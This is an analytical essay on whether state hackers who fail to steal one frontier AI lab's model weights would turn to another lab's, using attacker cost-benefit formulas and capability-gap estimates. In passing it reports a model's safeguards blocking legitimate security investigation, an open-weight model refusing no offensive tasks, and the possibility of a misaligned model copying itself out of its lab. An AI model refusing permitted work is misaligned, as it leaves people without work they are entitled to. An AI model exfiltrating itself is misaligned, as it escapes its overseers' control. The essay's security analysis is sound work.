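# When one AI lab's model weights can stand in for another's in the eyes of a state attacker

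## Model weights, the labs that hold them and the states that might steal them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They hold almost everything the model can do, and anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer's consent. A small group of companies, the frontier labs, build the most capable general-purpose models and mostly keep the weights to themselves. Security researchers and some American legislators worry that foreign states will steal them. Because several labs build broadly similar models, a state that finds one lab too hard to steal from can try another. Stronger security at the first lab denies the state something it can't get elsewhere only if the other labs' weights would be much worse substitutes. Otherwise, it protects mainly the first lab, and the state still ends up with a frontier model.

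### What the file contains

A language model processes text through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are numbers used in these calculations, and training sets their values. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. A weight commonly takes up one or two bytes, so a model with two trillion weights takes up two to four terabytes. The American research organisation RAND (2024) put the size of frontier models in the terabytes and expected them to grow substantially.

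RAND worries more about the weights file than the rest of a lab's property because everything expensive about a model ends up in it. Training a model of the GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra generation took data, methods and an enormous amount of computing, at a reported cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only two more things: chips to run the model on, and the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations, which the thief might work out from the file itself. RAND priced running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's training bill would have paid for more than fifteen trillion tokens of output. The prices are old, but they give a sense of how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one.

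A thief who steals a model's weights gets a finished model but not the lab's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished know-how for building the next one.

### Closed and open-weight models

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on machines it controls. Customers send questions and get answers, and the developer can watch the traffic, refuse requests and shut accounts. In 2026, for example, Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on such a model are "effectively meaningless".

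A state that steals a closed model's weights can use the model as if it were open-weight. No lab can see what the state's officers ask it or cut them off. The state also doesn't have to put up with refusals, which can get in the way of legitimate work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate the breach because the safeguards on Claude models had mistaken its reverse engineering for an attack. An intelligence service doing offensive work would presumably be refused far more often.

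Stealing weights may also attract a state because a lab's best model may be closed to the public, in which case the state could not get access by opening an account under a false name. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work.

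### The labs at the frontier

The five companies that Ro Khanna wrote to about weight theft at the end of September 2026 make a workable list of frontier labs, since nobody keeps an official register. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). Khanna represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. Alper reported his letters to the companies' chief executives in a Reuters story, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

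The list is not a ranking, and the order at the top changes quickly. In October 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon about two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. In *AI #192*, a weekly commentary on AI, thezvi reported that Carbon had reached the top of an index kept by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, while outsiders still had no access to Carbon. A state that spends many months breaking into one lab may well find that another lab has taken the lead by the time it succeeds.

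Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Z.AI, follow close behind. Most of these companies have published the weights of their best models. Across dozens of tests, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts China's best models level with American models from six and a half months earlier. Moonshot likewise says its Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall but beats some of their advanced models at particular jobs, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

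### The state attacker

The usual vocabulary for state attackers comes from a 2024 RAND report, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. The report sorts cyber operations into five levels of operational capacity according to the resources and skill behind them. Each level includes all the abilities of the levels below it. Level three covers hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and level five covers highly resourced operations by states, with dedicated teams that tailor their work to a single target. The report also defines five security levels, each of which gives a lab the protection it needs against operations at the matching capacity level. The scale grades operations, so one state can appear at several levels, depending on how much it cares about a given target. Even the most advanced states mount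 level-five operations infrequently. A 2026 RAND report extends the scheme.

### The public record

The International AI Safety Report 2026 states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025. About nine months later, Alper wrote that few cases were known of malicious actors stealing weights. These statements are compatible if Alper was counting leaks. RAND had already counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly: a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. RAND did not attribute either leak to a state.

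In his letters, Khanna asked the five companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their security measures. In his view, a theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI at once. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, and none appears to have published an answer since.

The nearest thing to a new case is Fireworks AI, a start-up outside his list that runs models for other businesses. It suffered two breaches in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's finding that the first breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of customer accounts. So the intruders probably reached weights of some kind. But Fireworks is a hosting firm, and nothing suggests that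 the models were frontier ones. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reported that investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that works for money. A breach by such a group is a poor guide to what an intelligence service would do.

The October incident at a frontier lab that most alarmed thezvi was a breach of Anthropic's internal Slack by red-teamers, people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses. Access to staff conversations might reveal plans and methods, but it isn't evidence that anyone could have reached the weights.

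There is better evidence that states are trying. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China’s Nation-State Hacking Operations*, which draws on Google research from September 2026, reports that Chinese groups have targeted proprietary AI research and models. Google found that the targets also included government, military, healthcare and media organisations that use AI. The article also describes a campaign, running since at least April 2025, in which a China-aligned group tried to trick AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms into giving up their passwords. These attacks show interest in AI, but they don't show that anyone stole a frontier model, and much of the effort went to places that hold no frontier weights.

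The labs acknowledge the danger in general terms. In the filing for its stock market listing in October 2026, Anthropic warns that states, state-sponsored groups or insiders could gain unauthorised access to proprietary information, including its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies have good reason to list even remote risks in such a filing, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a theft is.

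The lack of public reports of theft offers little reassurance. Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. If, for illustration, each successful theft had a one-in-ten chance of coming to light, five thefts would all stay hidden about 59 per cent of the time (0.9^5). A victim may not know of a theft, or may know and keep quiet, and governments hold back part of what they learn. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), for instance, put some of its material on Chinese AI models into a classified annex. None of this is evidence that thefts have taken place, but the public record is too thin to show whether there have been none or several.

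No published record of weight thefts shows whether a state that failed at one lab went on to the next, so nobody outside the intelligence services can settle the question by counting cases. Any claim about what a state would do has to be inferred from what the weights would be worth to it, from how intelligence services choose targets in other fields, or from related behaviour such as distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Such claims deserve less confidence than claims based on a record of actual thefts, and a single well-documented case could overturn several of them.

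### Substitutes, complements, fallbacks and displacement

Four terms from economics and crime research make the question easier to handle.

One lab's weights are a *substitute* for another's when they serve the attacker's purpose nearly as well. Because states can have different purposes, the same two models can be substitutes for one state but not for another.

Two things are *complements* if each is worth more with the other, as a printer and ink are. Weights and chips are complements because weights are useless until someone runs them on chips. Weights and a lab's research know-how may be complements too.

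The *fallback model* is the best model the attacker can use without stealing one. It may be open-weight or built in the attacker's own country. Hackers already use such models. Researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in 2026 that attackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. A theft adds the difference in capability between the stolen model and the fallback, which the *lead time* expresses in months. On the estimate from 80,000 Hours, a Chinese agency that stole the best American model would gain about six and a half months over what Chinese companies already offer, at least on the kinds of work the tests cover.

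Fallbacks can also get worse. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without releasing the weights, and that China's Ministry of Commerce has drafted export rules that could limit the deployment of "world-leading" language models abroad. Beijing could presumably still use a Qwen model whose weights Alibaba withholds. But a third country that has relied on downloading Chinese models might lose its fallback, and would then have more to gain from stealing any frontier model, American or Chinese.

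*Displacement* is the movement of attack effort to another lab after the first becomes harder to steal from, much as a burglar who sees a new lock on one house tries the house next door. How far the comparison applies to states is an open question. RAND points out that states maintain attack capabilities and use them many times, so one more operation costs them far less than the first. This makes it easier to move to a second lab. However, the dedicated teams at the top level tailor their work to one organisation, and much of that work is lost when the target changes. A large state may not need to move at all, because it can try several labs at once. RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, as FBI director, which implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers, although few of them can be suited to an operation of this kind. An intelligence unit is also less free than a burglar to choose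 its target, because it works under *tasking*, the instructions that specify what it should collect and sometimes from whom. A unit ordered to collect from one named company can't switch to a rival when that company improves its security.

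## What it means for one lab's weights to replace another's

A state that fails to steal one lab's weights will try another lab only if the second lab's model is a real improvement on what the state can already run and the odds of getting it justify the effort. A short formula combines these considerations.

### The value test

Take one use at a time, such as finding flaws in software. Let V be what a lab's weights are worth to the attacker for that use, beyond what the fallback model already provides. Let p be the chance that an attempt to steal them succeeds. Let c be the cost of trying, including the harm to the attacker if someone discovers the attempt. The attempt is then worth

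p × V − c

An attacker who follows this formula targets the lab with the highest result, or no lab if every result is negative. *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), a game-theory paper, gives its attacker the same rule for choosing among facilities. *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018) has an example in which a successful attack is worth $50,000. A hasty attempt costs $5,000 and succeeds 9 per cent of the time, so it loses $500 on average. A careful one costs $15,000 and succeeds 72 per cent of the time, so it gains $21,000 on average. Tripling the spending is easily worthwhile here because the prize is large compared with the cost, and the prize could be far larger for frontier weights.

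The *degree of substitution* is V for lab B divided by V for lab A. If the ratio is close to 1, B's weights would serve the attacker about as well as A's. If it is close to 0, B's weights would hardly help.

The numbers in this example are fictional. Lab A's weights are worth 100 to the attacker and lab B's are worth 75. An attempt on either lab costs 10 and has a 30 per cent chance of success. Lab A then improves its security, which cuts the attacker's chance there to 15 per cent. The last row repeats that situation with a much less useful model at lab B.

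| Situation | Attempt on A | Attempt on B | Attacker's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal security, B worth 75 | 0.30 × 100 − 10 = 20 | 0.30 × 75 − 10 = 12.5 | A |
| A halves the chance of success, B worth 75 | 0.15 × 100 − 10 = 5 | 12.5 | B |
| A halves the chance of success, B worth 30 | 5 | 0.30 × 30 − 10 = −1 | A |

When attempts on the two labs cost the same, the attacker prefers B if the degree of substitution is greater than the chance of success at A divided by the chance at B. After A's improvement that ratio is 0.15/0.30, or one half, so the attacker moves to B if B's weights are worth more than 50. If theft were only a tenth as likely to succeed at A as at B, a degree of substitution just over one tenth would make B the better target. But B's weights would still have to be worth more than 33 to cover the cost of the attempt, or the attacker would give up on both labs.

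Lab A and its government may value the same improvement very differently. When B's weights are worth 75, A's risk falls from 30 per cent to zero, because the attacker switches to B. When they are worth 30, A's risk falls only to 15 per cent. In the model in *Understanding and influencing attackers' decisions* (Cremonini and Nizovtsev, 2006), a security measure likewise has a stronger effect if attackers can compare targets and switch between them. But an attacker who switches to B still has a 30 per cent chance of getting a frontier model, so a government that wants to prevent that gains little.

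### Replacing a model and adding to it

B's weights can substitute for A's in two senses. They can be good enough to use in place of A's, which the degree of substitution measures, or they can add little once the attacker holds A's. The second sense depends on the value of holding both sets of weights, which can't be determined from V for each lab alone.

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, apply the second sense to pieces of information. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella learns less from a barometer if she has already seen the clouds. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each predicts rain only weakly but the two together predict it well. Chen and Waggoner stress that the value of information depends on the decision it is used for, and they largely rule out pairs that would be substitutes for every possible decision. The same probably holds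 for models, so the value test covers one use at a time.

*All Substitution Is Local* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) considers a decision-maker with two sources of information and three possible actions, and varies only the decision-maker's initial beliefs. Under one set of beliefs, each source is worth 2.5 alone, so either could stand in for the other, and the second is worth only about 0.09 once the first is known. Under another set, one source is worth about 0.69 alone and the other about 0.06. The weaker source would be a very poor replacement for the stronger one, but its value more than doubles after the decision-maker has consulted the stronger one. The sources become substitutes only when both bear on the same choice and the first largely settles it.

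Weights are tools rather than facts about the world, so these theorems don't strictly apply to them. But with tools, too, one sense can hold without the other. Suppose in the fictional example that both sets of weights together are worth 150. B's weights are still three quarters as good as A's, which may be good enough. But an attacker who already holds A's would gain another 50 from B's. At B's original odds, the second attempt is worth 0.30 × 50 − 10 = 5, so the attacker goes ahead. The extra value might come from B's model being better at some tasks, or from using each model to check the other's work.

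An attacker has a reason to try both labs even if B's weights would add nothing to A's, because the attempt on A may fail. At the original odds it fails 70 per cent of the time, and B's weights are then worth their full 75. A simultaneous attempt on B is therefore worth 0.30 × 0.70 × 75 − 10, or 5.75. This assumes that the attacker has enough skilled people for both operations and that failure at one lab doesn't make failure at the other more likely. A large state may well have enough people.

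### What a state would want the weights for

V depends on the purpose of the theft, and there is no public list of any state's purposes. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee gives his own list, which he dictated in seven minutes and polished for an hour. The list is useful as a set of possibilities, but it isn't evidence of what any government intends.

Two of the seven items are reasons against stealing, as one of his readers pointed out. The first is that a thief wouldn't make money by selling public access to the model. A state like Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI on price, and if the stolen model was unreleased, the lab could release it and win the customers back. The second is that the weights come without most of the lab's algorithmic secrets. Banerjee allows an exception for a model trained on the lab's internal documents, since the thief could then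 question it about them. The same reader doubted that current models contain much of that information.

His reasons for stealing apply to different labs in different ways:

- **Misuse without safeguards.** The thief could retrain the model to help with mass surveillance or weapons. Any lab's weights will do if the model is capable enough.
- **Sale to another state.** Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts that the weights would be worth so much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The buyer would presumably make the same comparison with its own fallback.
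- **Access before release.** A lab may be using a model internally that greatly speeds up AI research. Banerjee imagines one that speeds it up fivefold, which a lagging country could steal to accelerate its own work. Another lab's weights would replace it only if that lab also had such a model.

The remaining two motives have little to do with states. Activists might publish a model because they believe in open software, and a misaligned model might copy itself out of the lab. Banerjee thinks a state is unlikely to publish stolen weights, because doing so would damage its diplomatic relations.

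He also notes that publishing the model, or selling access to it, would make the theft easy to prove. The developer could train a model to react distinctively to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any suspicious copy. So c also depends on how the model is used, since an agency that keeps it on its own machines runs less risk of exposure than one that shares it. Banerjee adds that labs would probably tighten their security after a theft, which might leave the attacker with only one chance, though he wouldn't be surprised if there were many. If a theft at A led B to tighten its security too, a state that wanted both labs' weights would have a reason to attempt both thefts at once.

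Ord (2025) raises a different doubt about V in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He considers a future in which labs stop increasing their spending on training and get better results by using a hundred times more computing on each answer. Stolen weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a model of the older size, a cost he expects to fall about fourfold a year. The thief would still have to pay for the answers, which at large scale would cost far more than the training did. The argument fits a state that could have trained a similar model itself, but the weights can be worth much more than the cost of training to a state that lacks the methods or the chips for a large training run.

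### Three ways that value depends on capability

For many uses, value rises smoothly with capability. A slightly better translator or programmer saves an agency slightly more work. Suppose model A scores 90, model B scores 85 and the state's fallback scores 80, and that each point is worth the same. B's score is 94 per cent of A's, but its degree of substitution is only one half, because B adds five points to the fallback and A adds ten. If the fallback improves to 84, B adds one point and A adds six, so the degree of substitution drops to one sixth. With a fallback of 50, it would be almost nine tenths. A state with a poor fallback can therefore settle for almost any frontier lab's weights, while a state nearly level with the frontier has reason to care which lab's weights it gets.

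V can also change with the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says closed models are more capable than open-weight ones on average, but the margin can be tiny on a particular task. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that in a test by Anthropic, Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. On that test alone, a thief who stole Mythos would gain two percentage points over a free download of GLM-5.3. But when the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on complete, multi-stage operations, the model completed only 3 of 13 at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment. The two sets of scenarios weren't identical, so the comparison is rough, but the gap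 is too large to dismiss.

Over a long operation, a small difference in reliability between two models can become close to all-or-nothing. If a job has twenty steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 36 per cent of the jobs. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes about 12 per cent.

In other cases *value appears only above a threshold*, because a model either can guide its user through some dangerous task or can't. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models will reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm", first in cyber and later in biology. If A and B are both above the threshold and the fallback is below it, B replaces A completely. If only A is above it, B is worth nothing for this purpose. If the fallback is already above it, neither A nor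 B is worth stealing.

The fallback may be good enough for one purpose but not for another. Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A foreign agency that relies on downloaded models could therefore have a good general assistant but a poor hacking tool, and it would value a frontier lab's weights mainly for hacking. But GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests, so an attacker who can download it gains little from stealing another model just to avoid refusals.

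*The value of stolen weights can also depend on where they put the thief relative to a rival state.* David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, has said that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. Because the original owner keeps its model, a theft from the leading American lab can at best bring China level, unless the stolen model also speeds up Chinese research. A theft from a lab that trails the leader would leave China behind the leader by the same distance. If only parity matters, the second lab's weights are a poor substitute even when the gap between the two labs is small. But a state whose rival is a neighbour without a frontier model would get ahead with either lab's weights, so for that state they are nearly interchangeable.

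### How long the value lasts

A frontier model soon has a successor. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 podcast by Rodriguez and Harris, Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, said that how much this reduces the value of a stolen model depends on the attacker's aim. Obsolescence matters when countries compete for the most capable models, although he thought a theft could still give the attacker years of advantage. It matters much less if the attacker wants to do something terrible that the model already makes possible, because a better model a few months later doesn't make the stolen one less dangerous.

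For an attacker with that second aim, last year's model from a lagging lab may be as good as this year's best, so long as both are above the threshold. This gives the attacker considerably more labs to choose from. However, V is still measured against the fallback, so once an open-weight model can do the same harm, the theft adds nothing, even though the stolen model is as dangerous as before. Some uses also lose their value when victims improve their defences, as when software companies fix the flaws that a model is good at exploiting.

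Nevo's "years of advantage" now looks high for the competitive aim. He was speaking in August 2024, when open-weight models were a weaker alternative. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a similar claim, that a theft could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". But 80,000 Hours estimated the gap between Chinese and American models at about six and a half months, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. A theft might still be worth years if a lab had an unreleased model far ahead of anything public, or if other countries lost access to Chinese models.

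### Where the formula fails

States probably don't estimate what intelligence is worth before they collect it. The SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russia, began in 2019. As Nevo recounts in the same podcast, the attackers gained access to 18,000 organisations through one software supplier and then selected more than 200 for closer attention, most of which they had not chosen beforehand.

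A planner can use the formula without knowing exactly what each lab's weights are worth, because it requires only a comparison. In the fictional example, the planner has to judge whether B's weights are worth more than half as much as A's, and many different guesses would lead to the same decision.

The planner may get even that wrong, because nobody outside the lab knows exactly what a model can do before trying it, especially if it is unreleased. Suppose the attacker thinks B's weights are equally likely to be worth 75 or 30. The average is 52.5, so an attempt on B looks worth 5.75, slightly more than the 5 for an attempt on the better-protected lab A. The attacker moves to B, with a 50% chance of having chosen the wrong lab. It may know even less about p. If outsiders can't see lab A's security improvements, an attacker may keep trying there long after B has become the easier target.

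Attempts to steal from different labs aren't always independent. Schechter and Smith (2003), in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, study thieves who use one flaw against many organisations that have installed the same system. If two labs rely on the same supplier, the second theft could take much less effort than the first, so the second lab might be worth robbing even if its weights add little to the first's.

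Defenders also have to guess at V. *Risk analysis beyond vulnerability and resilience* (2019) models a defender who protects airports in order of air traffic and an attacker who chooses them by city population. The defender starts with Chicago but the attacker goes to Los Angeles, so protecting the first airport achieves nothing. By the paper's measure, the average benefit of defence against a single attack falls from 11 per cent to about 5 per cent. A government that protected AI labs in the order of a public ranking could make the same mistake if the attacker cared about a skill the ranking doesn't cover, or wanted to steal from the most famous company.

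## How much a gap of months matters

Nobody outside a government can measure what stolen weights would be worth to it, but analysts can roughly measure how far apart the labs' released models are and how far the best of them are ahead of models that anyone can download. They usually give both gaps in months. Together, these gaps give an estimate of how well one lab's weights would replace another's. The estimate suits general-purpose work, where a better model is worth steadily more, but it is unreliable for uses that require a minimum level of capability.

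### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for AI models, and it stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks, initially nearly 40, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI explained at the launch that a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it. Because each depends on the other, a statistical model estimates both at once, which it can do with a large enough table of results. Examiners can similarly work out which of two exam papers was harder if enough students sit both. Two AI models' scores can therefore be compared even if nobody has run them on the same benchmark.

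CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) sets out a simple version of the same idea. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American government's standards institute. In its version, a model with ability θ that attempts a task of difficulty δ succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's chart, another 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise that success rate to about 91 per cent.

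ECI points have no natural meaning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The points can be converted into months because the record score has risen at a fairly steady rate. Epoch AI finds that it has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Epoch AI had earlier put the rate at about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then. At 14 or 15 points a year, a month of progress is worth about 1.2 points.

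### Where the labs stand

Epoch AI's August 2026 table has scores for all five labs that Khanna wrote to. The last column converts each lab's gap in points to months, at a rate of 14 to 15 points a year.

| Lab | Best model with a score | Released | ECI | Months behind the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.3 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 161.0 | about a week |
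| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 155.1 | about 5 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 154.6 | about 5½ |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | 148.9 | about 10 |

The figures for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI are based on models from the first half of the year. Google has since announced Gemini 4, so its gap may now be much smaller, or gone.

The top two have moved since August. In September, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, a gap of less than two months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it scored 174 to Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That put Anthropic five points ahead, or about four months at the usual rate. The lead may not have lasted. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its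 next model, came out eight days after Fable 5.2, and in early December thezvi's *AI #197* called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. He also thought it had become less useful in many ways and kept working mostly with Claude Opus 5.5.

These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 in November. That difference equals about two and a half months of progress, more than the September gap between the two labs. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.4 in one copy of Epoch AI's data and 161.3 in the August table. In that table, its confidence interval runs from 158 to 170, or about ten months of progress, and the interval for Claude Fable 5 is nearly the same.

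Two models can be compared even when their ranges overlap, because their scores can share the same errors. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch's new Bayesian method allows direct comparisons between models. Bogaart and colleagues report a 99 per cent probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but only 72 per cent that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A state planner who chose Astra over Opus 5.5 because of the index would have more than a one-in-four chance of picking the weaker model. A gap of a month or two should therefore rarely decide which lab to attack, though a gap of four months probably reflects a real difference.

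### How often the lead changes

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead changed 17 times between then and June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* puts the median stay at the top at about seven weeks. The longest stay since GPT-4's, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

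If a theft takes six months from the decision to the delivery of the weights, three or four models may have led the index in that time. The ranking at the time of the decision is therefore only a rough guide to which labs will be near the top when the weights arrive. Two labs that keep overtaking each other are close to interchangeable when the attacker is planning, even if one is clearly ahead on the day of the theft.

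However, the count of 17 is by model, and a lab's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. In Epoch's August table, seven models set records between August 2025 and April 2026, and six were OpenAI's. The exception, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, led for about three weeks. A state that targeted OpenAI throughout that period would have been targeting the leading lab nearly all the time. So the frequent changes in the leading model are weaker evidence that labs are interchangeable than they seem.

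A lab can also lose its lead by choosing to slow down. Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* that Anthropic delayed its next frontier model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by six weeks. Six weeks is nearly as long as the median stay at the top.

### How far the labs are ahead of free models

For most states the fallback is an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a May 2026 study by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, which found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. An earlier Epoch AI measurement found a gap of three months, or around 7 points.

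The gap in months is shorter than the gap in points would suggest. At 14 to 15 points a year, 8 points should take more than six months. Part of the explanation is that the record was rising unusually fast. It rose 6.6 points in the 4.4 months between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. At that rate, about 18 points a year, 8 points take a little over five months. Another part may be that records come in jumps. Suppose a new closed model raises the record from 150 to 156, and four months later an open model scores 151. The open model is four months behind, because no closed model had reached 151 before the jump. But it is still five points below the model that made the jump, and further below any better model released since.

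CAISI assessed one model, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. It judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. For cyber skills alone, the lag was four months. CAISI fitted its statistical model to results from 15 benchmarks and 35 AI models. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and it tested the newest American models with some of their safeguards switched off so that refusals wouldn't lower their scores.

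Epoch's August scores are consistent with CAISI's view that GLM-5.2 resembles GPT-5.2, giving them 152.7 and 153.8 points respectively. But they put GLM-5.2 further behind than Epoch's four-month average. Gemini 3 Pro had already passed 152.7 by November 2025, seven months before GLM-5.2 came out. GLM-5.2 was also 8.6 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, or about seven months at the usual rate. The gap for one model can differ from an average over several, and Epoch may have revised some scores since May.

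A third measure gives a much shorter lag. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index to measure the time between an open model's release and that of the first closed model with at least the same score. GLM-5.2 came out only 3.4 months after its closed match, GPT-5.4. The same page lists the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, well ahead of both, with 60 points to GLM-5.2's 51.

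GLM-5.2 is 3.4, six or seven months behind, depending on the method. These estimates are closer than they seem. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out nearly three months apart but differ by only 2.5 ECI points, so a slightly different mix of benchmarks is enough to match GLM-5.2 with one instead of the other, which changes the estimated lag by nearly three months.

The mix of benchmarks matters because some hardly separate the models any more. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a public set of software repairs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. The gap was much wider on PortBench, CAISI's own private test of rewriting command-line tools in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or not,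 so the private result is probably a better guide to how the models would handle unfamiliar work. This is a reason to suspect that indexes based on public benchmarks understate L, the leading lab's lead over the fallback, at least for programming.

Developers' own estimates of the gap tend to be the most flattering. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which would make it two months behind at most, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On Epoch's August scores, V4 Pro is just below GPT-5, which came out more than eight months before it.

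Even if Beijing can use the Qwen models whose weights Alibaba withholds, its fallback is only slightly better than everyone else's. Qwen3.7-Max scored 153.2 in August, half a point above GLM-5.2.

Estimating the value of a theft requires a forecast of L, the time the fallback will take to catch up with the stolen model. The lags reported here measure how long it took to catch up with older models. They also depend on the date of measurement, because the lag is shortest on the day of a big open-weight release and then grows until the next one. Four to seven months seems a fair range for L in 2026. The upper half has better support, from CAISI, from Epoch's August scores and from the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives for Chinese models in general.

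### From months to a degree of substitution

Suppose the best lab's model is L months ahead of the fallback on the day of the theft. The stolen copy doesn't improve but the fallback does, so after L months the thief's advantage is gone. The thief also needs d months to get the model running, which leaves L − d months in which the stolen model is better than anything the thief could have had for free.

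A rival lab's model that trails the leader by g months starts with a smaller lead, L − g, and leaves only L − g − d months of advantage. If the value of a theft is proportional to the months of advantage, the degree of substitution is

(L − g − d) / (L − d)

This equals 1 − g / (L − d). If L − g − d is zero or less, the fallback overtakes the rival's model before the thief can use it, so the rival's weights are worth nothing to the thief.

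The next table assumes a delay of half a month.

| Leader's lead over the fallback (L) | Months of advantage from the leader's weights | Rival one month behind | Rival three months behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 3.5 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| 7 months | 6.5 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 10 months | 9.5 | 0.89 | 0.68 |

A three-month gap between two labs matters little if free models are ten months behind the leader, but it removes most of the second lab's value to a thief if they are four months behind. The gap also matters more the longer the thief takes to get a stolen model running. If free models are four months behind and setup takes two months, the thief can count on only two months of advantage from the leader's model. A model one month behind the leader's is then worth half as much, compared with 71% as much if setup takes half a month. Setup time depends on the thief's chips and engineers,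 which differ a good deal between states.

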